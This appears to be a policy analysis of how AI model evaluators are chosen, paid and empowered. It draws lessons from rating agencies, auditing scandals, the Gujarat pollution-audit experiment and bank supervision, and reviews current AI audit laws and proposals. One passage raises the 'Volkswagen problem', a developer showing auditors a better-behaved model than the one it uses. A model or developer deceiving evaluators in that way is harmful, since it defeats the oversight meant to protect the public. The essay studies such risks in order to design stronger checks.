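The administration has its own doubts about private evaluators. Curi reported that in September 2026, critics singled out METR staff for their ties to effective altruism and to AI companies. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its supporters have put a lot of money into AI safety. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that leading figures in the administration attacked the movement that same week.

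The two complaints suggest opposite errors. An evaluator with friends at Anthropic might be too gentle with the company, while one who joined the field because they feared an AI catastrophe might be too quick to see danger. METR's published reviews don't fit the second worry very well, since it has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. Shared beliefs could still affect what METR studies, because a field whose donors and staff worry most about losing control of AI may neglect more ordinary failures.

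Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defense contractor Booz Allen, complained that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary with the wording of a prompt. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients and has fewer ties to effective altruism, but as a government contractor it has reason to stay on good terms with the government.

The White House would rather have the industry police itself. One official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and that "these people are not 12-year-olds." But if an evaluator is unreliable because its staff are too close to a developer, it makes little sense to replace them with the developer's own staff. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. These reviewers would have expertise without close ties to the developer, but rivals would have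 a strong incentive to exaggerate each other's faults and would be reluctant to share their secrets.

### Whether government money makes evaluators more independent

A government grant makes an evaluator less dependent on developers for income. AISI loses no revenue when METR criticizes Anthropic, and a government worried about cyberattacks has good reason to want bad news early. Even with a grant, METR still has to negotiate access with each company.

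Governments also want things from developers. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the government case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the department and the NCSC jointly run a center that is exploring how to use frontier AI in the government's own cyber defense. So the department that funds the testing of these models may also become a customer for them. It might prefer to hear that a model needs better safeguards than that nobody should use it.

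The share of an evaluator's income that comes from one funder matters more than who the funder is. An evaluator that got 5% of its budget from a government could risk offending it. If the share were 60%, a new minister could do as much damage as an angry developer, and an election could change the government's priorities even if the evaluator had done nothing wrong. METR is probably closer to the first case, because it has many private donors and works with several governments, but it doesn't publish how much AISI gives.

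A multi-year contract gives an evaluator some protection, as long as officials can't cancel it over an unwelcome result. The Commission's three-year arrangement with SecureBio's consortium at least does not have to be renewed after every report. An evaluator paid by the Commission would still need the right to publish against the Commission's wishes, and would have to negotiate for that right as carefully as METR has with Anthropic.

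## What credit rating agencies and auditors show about paid judgment

Rating agencies and financial auditors have faced the question of who should pay them for much longer than AI evaluators have. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, which is a loan that investors can buy and sell. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts. In both industries, the company being assessed usually chooses and pays the assessor. For bond ratings, this arrangement is called issuer-pays, because the borrower issues the bond.

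### How borrowers came to pay for their ratings

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, in a manual he sold to investors. The main agencies kept charging investors until the late 1960s and early 1970s, when they began charging issuers and made the ratings free to the public. Nobody has thoroughly explained the change. *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2013) suggests that the agencies feared investors would photocopy the manuals and had noticed how much issuers needed ratings. Since 1936, US regulators had barred banks from buying bonds that the recognized agencies considered speculative.

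The conflict of interest was publicly known. In 1968 a reporter asked a vice president of Standard & Poor's (S&P) whether fees from issuers might create one, and the vice president said no. That answer proved fairly accurate for about three decades. White found no noticeable cases in which the agencies gave in to issuers over ordinary corporate, municipal or government bonds. An agency that gives undeserved ratings will eventually lose investors' trust, and issuers will then have little reason to pay for its opinion.

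Regulation weakened this restraint, because a bank needed a rating before it could buy a bond, even if it distrusted the rating. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began designating the agencies whose ratings counted for regulatory purposes. At the end of 2000 only S&P, Moody's and Fitch held the designation.

### S&P's ratings before and after 1974

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment models. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bond. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bond quality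 can't explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, roughly as if it had moved one bond in five up a full category. The increase lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or weaker credit.

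*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reinterprets these results. An issuer that pays an agency also signs a contract with it, and may therefore share more private information. Agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults relative to agencies that charged investors. When they were more optimistic about a company, it tended to earn higher profits later, which suggests that the higher ratings were at least partly better informed.

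Both explanations could be true. Bias better explains why S&P was more generous only to certain issuers, though an agency might also learn most from its largest clients. AI evaluators are in a similar position. Apollo's research partnership with OpenAI could make it both better informed and more lenient.

### Mortgage bonds and rating shopping

The issuer-pays model did much more damage when the agencies began rating large numbers of mortgage securities. A bank would pool hundreds or thousands of home loans and sell bonds backed by the borrowers' payments. It divided the bonds into layers, with the senior layer paid first and the junior layer taking the first losses. Investors could hardly investigate every homeowner, so they relied on the agencies to say how safe each layer was.

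An ordinary company might issue bonds every few years, so an agency could risk offending it. A small number of banks packaged mortgages, and they brought the agencies a constant supply of new deals. These banks could also ask several agencies for their likely rating and hire the most favourable one, a practice called rating shopping.

Shopping for ratings inflates them even if every agency is honest. White describes a model in which agencies are right on average but make random errors, and the issuer publishes only the best result. If three agencies make independent errors of the same typical size, the highest of their ratings will on average be about 0.85 standard errors too high. Developers benefited from luck in the same way when they tested many variants on Arena's leaderboard. A developer that commissioned three private evaluations and released only the most reassuring one could mislead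 the public even if all three evaluators were honest.

Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) were bonds that banks often built from layers of other mortgage securities. By June 2009, S&P had downgraded 90% of the CDOs from 2005 to 2007 that it had given its top rating, and 80% had fallen below investment grade. It had downgraded 63% of simpler mortgage securities with top ratings. White thinks the agencies would have been too optimistic anyway, because nearly everyone in the housing market believed that prices would keep rising. But studies of individual deals found that issuers shopped for ratings and got better ones by doing so.

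The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends issuer-pays by pointing out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the bonds in roughly the right order. But a bank that bought a bond rated almost riskless needed the grade itself to be right. Similarly, an AI evaluator could rank five models correctly and still overstate how safe all of them are.

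### Reforms that left the issuer in charge

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for their work upfront, so an agency would earn something even if the issuer then hired a competitor. Congress could do less through the SEC, because a law it passed in 2006 barred the SEC from influencing the agencies' ratings or business models.

During the debate on the Dodd–Frank financial reform bill in 2010, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board overseen by the SEC should choose which agency gave each mortgage security or similar product its first rating. The issuer would still pay for the rating but could no longer shop for a favorable one. The Senate approved the proposal, but the final law required the SEC to study it first. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and never set up the system.

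In 2013, the European Union adopted a rule requiring issuers to change rating agencies after four years, but only for resecuritizations, which are securities made from other securities. Few investors still wanted these after the crisis, and the rule exempted small agencies. We therefore can't learn much from either reform about what would happen if rating agencies could no longer depend on repeat business.

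### Enron's auditor

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron until Enron went bankrupt in late 2001. Enron had used complicated partnerships to hide debts and exaggerate profits. In 2000 it paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. During the discussion, one of them noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year.

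Andersen had worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so it could easily have survived losing Enron as a client. Its Houston office, which ran the audit, depended on Enron much more. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took the specialist off Enron's account. This weakens the argument that Accenture can judge Anthropic freely because evaluation would bring in well under 1% of Accenture's revenue. The contract may matter much more to the staff who do the evaluating than to the firm as a whole.

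Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had lost its clients and collapsed. Its reputation had been worth far more than Enron's fees, but this did not make its Houston partners careful enough.

The big accounting firms also reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review only weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, though the review did not cover the Enron audit. Gyges writes that societies mostly limit industry self-regulation to entertainment, such as film ratings. American auditing, which largely regulated itself until 2002, was an exception, but Andersen's case supports Gyges's wider doubts about self-regulation.

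### What Sarbanes–Oxley changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It created a nonprofit oversight board that registers the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand it over after five years. It also made independent members of the company's board, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

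Studies suggest that inspection improves audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the US board inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors checked companies listed in New York. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux reported in 2016 that auditors the board could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that refused inspections may differ in other ways, so inspection may not explain the whole difference.

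Inspection works less well if the firm knows what the inspectors will look at. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019, partly because senior staff had obtained the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's confidential lists of planned inspections and revised some of the paperwork for those audits. KPMG got some of the information through people it had hired from the board.

The evidence on partner rotation is also fairly encouraging. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied Chinese audits and found that auditors demanded more corrections to a client's accounts in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation, and again in the new partner's first year. The departing partner probably expected the successor to notice anything they had let pass. An AI evaluator who knew another team would take over their files might be more careful for the same reason.

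The evidence about consulting is less clear. A well-known 2002 American study found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. Such warnings are public and fairly easy to check afterwards, so an auditor might be strict about them but lenient about smaller matters.

None of these American rules stopped the client from choosing and paying its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reviewed such reforms in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They knew of none anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they tried one themselves.

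### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Its teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports.

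Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all privately agreed that the results were unreliable.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years on an experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, selected at random, came under new rules:

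- The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, instead of a fee from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

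Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than much lower ones. Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80%.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that the plants' average pollution had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations. The drop was modest compared with the usual differences between plants, but most of it came from the dirtiest ones. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so these plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

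Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests that honest reporting depends heavily on the auditor's situation as well as on who the auditor is, which matters for arguments about AI evaluators' integrity.

Higher pay alone can't explain the change. An auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them spent about 26,000 rupees more per plant but received, on average, only about 21,000 more.

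The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate benefit in the second year. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, auditors could still attract clients by being lenient, and without back-checks, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. Gujarat's old three-year limit on how long an auditor could work for the same plant had not prevented false reports, which suggests that rotation alone is not enough.

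### When leniency pays

An example with invented figures shows why these changes might have worked. Suppose an evaluator has a client worth $10 million in future business. A harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points, so it costs the evaluator $3 million on average. A lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed and destroying $20 million worth of reputation, so it costs $1 million on average, which is $2 million less than the harsh report.

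| Situation | Average cost of a harsh report | Average cost of a lenient report |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses the evaluator | $3 million | $1 million |
| The client is one of many, worth $1 million | $0.3 million | $1 million |
| Back-checks raise the chance of exposure to 20% | $3 million | $4 million |
| Someone else assigns the client | None | $1 million |

The second row resembles the ordinary bond market, where no single company mattered much to an agency. The first row is closer to the market for mortgage securities. If the client still chooses the evaluator, honesty is in the evaluator's interest only when the chance of exposure is above 15%. If someone else assigns the client, even a small chance of exposure is enough, as long as the client has no other way to punish the evaluator.

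Research on ratings mostly fits this pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The agency that charged issuers was more generous than the one that charged investors, especially where it seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency. The team that monitored existing CDOs judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with new business, and the size of the disagreement predicted later downgrades.

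The calculation leaves out conscience, and many people in AI evaluation took the job because they worry about the technology. It also assumes that evaluators can tell which report is lenient. When the evidence is unclear, an evaluator who wants to keep a client can sincerely come to believe the milder interpretation.

### How AI evaluation differs

AI evaluators have even fewer possible clients than the agencies that rated mortgage securities, so a paid evaluator such as Apollo is much closer to the table's first row than to its second. METR charges no fees, but the same calculation applies to it if it values its access highly enough.

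The second difference is that AI evaluators have no accepted standard for judging whether a model could automate research or would undermine its developers. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same places, with the same equipment, against a legal limit. In AI evaluation, even METR's own team did not fully agree on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. If a second evaluator reached a different figure, nobody could easily tell whether the first had been lenient or had weighed the evidence differently.

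For narrower tests, back-checks might work better on AI than they did on factories. A plant's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the evaluator tested. A second team could then repeat a virology test or a simulated cyberattack under the same conditions. However, the developer may have replaced the model before anyone finishes checking the first report.

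Fast-changing models also make it harder for evaluators to build a reputation for accuracy. Investors eventually learn whether a bond defaulted, and an agency rates enough bonds that its mistakes show up in the statistics. An AI evaluator judges a few models a year, and the dangers it assesses will probably not occur even if a model is riskier than the report says. The chance that a lenient report will be discovered may therefore be well below the 5% in the example.

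Auditors of public companies can lose their registration, and investors can sue them. AI evaluators have no comparable licence to lose, and it is unclear whether a member of the public could sue one over a careless report. Legal liability wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, though. Rating agencies defended themselves for years by arguing that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech. The US government sued S&P in 2013 over ratings from 2004 to 2007, and S&P settled with it and a group of states for $1.375 billion in 2015, years after the financial crisis had ended. The threat of lawsuits might also lead AI evaluators to add so many caveats that their reports became useless.

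AI evaluators currently have an advantage over rating agencies because developers can usually release a model without an outsider's approval. Developers therefore have less reason to shop for a favourable evaluator than a bank that couldn't sell its bonds without a good rating. That could change if governments made approval a condition of release. When regulators wrote bond ratings into law, they made the ratings more valuable without making them more accurate.

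### Embedded evaluators and bank supervisors

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. A US bank supervisor can demand records, lower the bank's official rating, and have the regulator restrict the bank's business or remove its managers. METR has none of these powers. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

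Bank supervisors have legal powers but have still had some of the problems that critics see in METR. Some US regulators are funded by fees from the banks they supervise, and a bank can sometimes change regulators by changing its type of licence. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had provided more than a tenth of its main regulator's revenue. Congress abolished that regulator after the crisis.

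Supervisors who work inside banks can also become too deferential. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to review its supervision. Beim reported that staff deferred to the banks and were reluctant to contradict their own superiors. Carmen Segarra, who was later assigned to Goldman Sachs, claimed that the New York Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true.

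More staff would not necessarily have helped. The main regulator of JPMorgan Chase had about 65 examiners at the bank in 2012, when some of its traders lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted important information about the trades from its regular reports, and that the examiners had not followed up on warning signs. METR has six people at Anthropic studying technology that its own developers don't fully understand.

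Larger studies give more mixed evidence on whether supervisors are captured, meaning that they come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Many American banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, so the economist Sumit Agarwal and colleagues could compare how the two treated the same bank. In 2014 they reported that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The state examiners seemed more lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. The researchers found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained the leniency.

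Three economists at the New York Fed found in 2020 that banks that supervisors gave more attention had less risky loan portfolios than similar banks, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. The New York Fed is itself a bank supervisor, but the result is still a reason to think that embedding can be useful even when the people doing it are imperfect.

METR can publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, whereas bank examiners' ratings of individual banks are confidential by law. Examiners can work in private because they have the power to make a bank change. Until an evaluator has similar powers, it has to rely mostly on public pressure, so redactions can weaken METR more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now wants legislation to cover both auditing and embedded evaluators, which could make his comparison with banks more accurate.

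## Proposals and laws on who chooses, pays and empowers evaluators

Researchers, companies and members of Congress have proposed several ways to make evaluators more independent of developers. Most of these proposals would still let developers choose their own evaluators, and the rules already in force require even less independence.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan, in which private auditors would examine whole companies. They would check a developer's security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, as well as the models themselves. The plan grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage left OpenAI and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits.

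| Level | What the auditor can judge | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system's properties, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes, this is the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | No |
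| AAL-4 | All of this, and whether the company has deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

METR's test of a Mythos 5 snapshot looks like AAL-1, since METR relied partly on Anthropic's own data. METR staff inside Anthropic can look further into how the company works, which is closer to AAL-2. An AAL-3 auditor would presumably have to check what evaluators now accept on trust, such as whether the records they receive are complete.

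AAL-4 deals with what Lawfare calls the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. A developer could similarly show auditors a better-behaved model than the one it uses. Ruling this out would take verification strong enough to support a treaty between rival states.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their main assumptions stop being true. A finding about one version of a model would then expire if the developer changed the model substantially, whereas a system card can stay online unchanged for years.

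The levels measure the quality of the evidence, but an auditor with excellent evidence can still be lenient to keep a client. Brundage and colleagues separately call for auditors to disclose financial relationships, for people who move between auditing and industry to wait before starting the new job, and for standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. On payment, they say only that alternatives need urgent exploration.

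The plan covers access and personal ties fairly thoroughly. Boards and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. The plan also recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Auditors would still need a law or a contract to gain access to a company that refused them.

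The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain from more demand for audits. These staff also know better than most what evaluators cannot learn with their current access.

### Licensed private regulators

A second family of proposals would create independent verification organizations (IVOs). AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". The government would decide what safety outcomes it wants and license private organizations to check for them. Each developer would have to pay a licensed organization to oversee it. The organizations would compete, and the government could hold them to account for poor work.

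Supporters argue that legislators know too little about frontier AI to write detailed rules, and that any such rules would soon be out of date. Private verifiers could hire specialists and change their tests without waiting for a new law.

Connecticut passed a law in the spring of 2026 for a pilot with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which failed, would have gone further by giving certified developers protection from liability. Virginia has asked a commission to study the use of IVOs.

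AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that certify them, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. Licensing sets a minimum standard for IVOs, but a developer could still pick the most lenient one that meets it. If five equally accurate IVOs assessed the same developer, the most favourable assessment would on average be about 1.2 standard errors too favourable, as happens in rating shopping. A developer couldn't know in advance which IVO would give that assessment, but it could learn a lot from their published methods and earlier reports.

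Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned the idea into model legislation, compares verification to an independent crash test in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. It says existing transparency laws leave developers to grade their own work. But carmakers do not choose who runs the best-known American crash tests. The government runs one set and an institute funded by insurers runs the other.

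### Mandatory insurance

AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, while a verifier might lose only its reputation.

Insurers already act as private regulators in other industries, according to the Institute for Law and AI. They want to attract customers with lower premiums, and reducing risk is the most direct way to lower them. They also profit from preventing claims on policies they have already sold. Car insurers therefore offer safety training and use devices that monitor driving.

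Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer agrees to pay up to $5 billion if a model causes a disaster. It puts the chance of a full claim at 0.1% a year, but the true chance is 1%, so its average annual loss is $50 million instead of the $5 million it expected. Its leniency costs it $45 million a year, which gives it a financial reason to judge the risk accurately. However, if the disaster did $500 billion of damage, the insurer would still pay only $5 billion, so it would have little financial reason to care about the remaining $495 billion.

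Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude these risks from their policies. Insurance also depends on liability, since an insurer has nothing to pay if its customer can't lose in court. A liability shield like the one in SB 813 would therefore weaken the incentive proposed in AI Frontiers.

Under mandatory insurance, the developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but the insurer would have a reason to be strict. If a developer could not operate without cover, the insurer could demand access and refuse to insure a dangerous model. However, it would have little reason to publish its findings and might treat them as a trade secret.

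A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that verification has to come first, because insurers need someone outside the developers to assess the risk. On that view, the two proposals could work together, with the insurer hiring the evaluator.

### A common fund

Developers could also pay into a pool. A proposal in Tech Policy Press calls for the Frontier Model Forum to bring together the founding members of an AI Assessment Fund and provide its first money. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework also supports pooled funding, as well as licensing and safeguards against shopping for auditors.

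The sums would be small for the largest companies. A 1% levy on a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years would raise about $33 million a year, nearly half of METR's recent funding commitments.

A pooled fund protects an evaluator from retaliation by a single client, as long as that client does not also decide who gets the money. The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own body, so evaluators paid through it might still avoid a finding that embarrassed the whole industry. The Forum would also need random assignment and repeat measurements before it could expect results like those in Gujarat. Even then, a fund can't make a developer give evaluators access to its systems or let them publish.

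### Legal protection and shared conditions

A developer might sue evaluators or close their accounts for breaking its terms of use, and people harmed by a model might sue the evaluators who approved it. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" for good-faith research and auditing, provided the auditor follows established best practices. They also warn against leaving a gap in which nobody is liable.

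Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate against qualifying outside evaluators for testing a model and publishing the results, if the evaluators follow certain rules. This helps researchers who study a model after release, but it does not oblige a company to invite them back.

The main American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deals with the second risk. The bill, which has not become law, would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless the plaintiff proved by "clear and convincing evidence" that an IVO's deliberate misconduct had caused death or serious injury. If a careless IVO approved a model that then did $2 billion of damage without injuring anyone, the owners of the damaged property could not sue the IVO.

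Without some protection, small organizations might refuse the work. But this protection is so broad that IVOs' main reason to be careful would be the fear of losing their licence.

Evaluators can also set conditions for their own work, as the AI Evaluator Forum has done with AEF-1. An evaluator can still accept a job that falls short of this standard, and a developer can hire an evaluator who has never signed up to it. The standard would have more force if the leading evaluators all refused work on worse terms. They have some bargaining power because there are so few of them that developers would struggle to replace them.

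The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, suggests borrowing more from established professions. It wants public registers of members, regular checks of competence, a complaints process and published disciplinary decisions. These would create some consequences for breaking a shared standard, but because the field is small and close-knit, the people running a professional body would have to discipline their own friends and former colleagues.

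### What binds developers now

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses and pays | Access owed | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that signed it | The developer chooses; no fixed payment system | Adequate access and time | The developer reports to the Commission, which can restrict or fine it under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer, if it uses anyone | None | No automatic consequence |
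| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; due to apply from January 2027 | The developer, if it uses anyone | None | No automatic consequence |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The developer | Only broad terms | A committee of the developer's board reviews it |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | The developer, sometimes from a licensed list | Everything reasonably necessary | The government may suspend the model if the danger is imminent |

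The EU code is the strongest of the rules now in use. It calls for outside evaluation of models that could pose systemic risks, with two exceptions. A company can skip the evaluation if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more of them. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, though the AI Act's duties still apply to Meta.

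California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, and New York's is similar. A developer could comply with either by truthfully saying that it had used none. The Illinois legislature went further by passing SB 315, which requires independent audits, according to the privacy association IAPP.

The White House accord covers more of the leading companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised robust internal controls and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work. The accord also states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House,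 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to each hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. Each company will therefore choose its auditor before it has to settle the standards for the controls being audited. No date has been set for finishing an audit.

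Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out its worst risks. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is sound. Accenture and METR could both count as Anthropic's outside assessor despite having very different commercial ties to the company.

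Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, who leads the government's AI task force, may let companies set up their own body for safety and security standards. The companies that choose and pay the auditors would then also help decide what the auditors check.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to House committees on 23 July and was still pending in September.

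The bill would require two kinds of outside review. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own safety framework. Those that had spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The second review matters more because a company can easily pass the audit if its framework promises very little.

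The developer would hire both reviewers. For the yearly audit, the developer and the auditor could have no financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the result. The rules for IVOs are less definite because the Commerce Department would still have to write regulations on conflicts of interest and funding. It could license only organizations that had shown their independence from the AI industry. If it read this requirement literally, it might struggle to license any organization that earned most of its income from developers.

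The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators much stronger access and publication rights than any they have now. Developers would have to supply unredacted records and give access to staff and systems, including for risks from internal use. IVOs would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer could no longer veto a report or ask for a milder draft before any official saw it.

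The developer would publish a redacted version within 30 days, describing and justifying each redaction. The government could see the full text and review redactions that seemed too broad. Under this rule, an official could have checked Anthropic's reasons for removing most of METR's best evidence in November.

After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have a week to judge whether the response was adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

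The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but it does not clearly fine one that responds and rejects the advice, so less urgent problems might go unfixed. Regulations could later require corrective action.

The bill also defines acceptable safety loosely. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO that wanted to please a client could pass the client's model by being optimistic about benefits such as cures for disease or economic growth, without ignoring any danger.

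Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, although Anthropic's June framework had supported licensing. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would guard against a political decision but make it harder to act on an unfavourable evaluation. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill in Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a part that would override some state laws.

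### Developers' objections

Developers have practical reasons to resist a general duty to hire evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm a company's claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. It wants them to be rigorous, secure and suited to their purpose. A badly designed test can make a dangerous model look safe or needlessly delay a safe one. OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for evaluators reflects the same concern.

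These are good reasons for a developer to explain its model and correct factual errors, but they don't require it to choose the evaluator or approve the conclusions. The FRONTIER Act would let developers confine auditors' work to the developers' own premises and restrict note-taking, which would address much of the worry about leaks.

A $10 million annual audit would take about 0.3% of the AI budget of a developer spending $10 billion over three years, but it would be a serious burden for a startup. Desai also warns against standards that only the largest firms can afford. Industry critics of the FRONTIER Act's predecessor worried more broadly about its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

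The shortage of qualified evaluators is the hardest objection to answer. METR is small, and some of its staff are already at Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by delaying the duty until a year after the government licenses the first IVO with room for a client. It also calls for yearly reports from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are.

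A legal duty could make the shortage worse. Once every large developer needs a report, some will want the quickest and least troublesome one the law allows, and new firms will appear to sell it. There would then be more audits, but their average quality would be lower.

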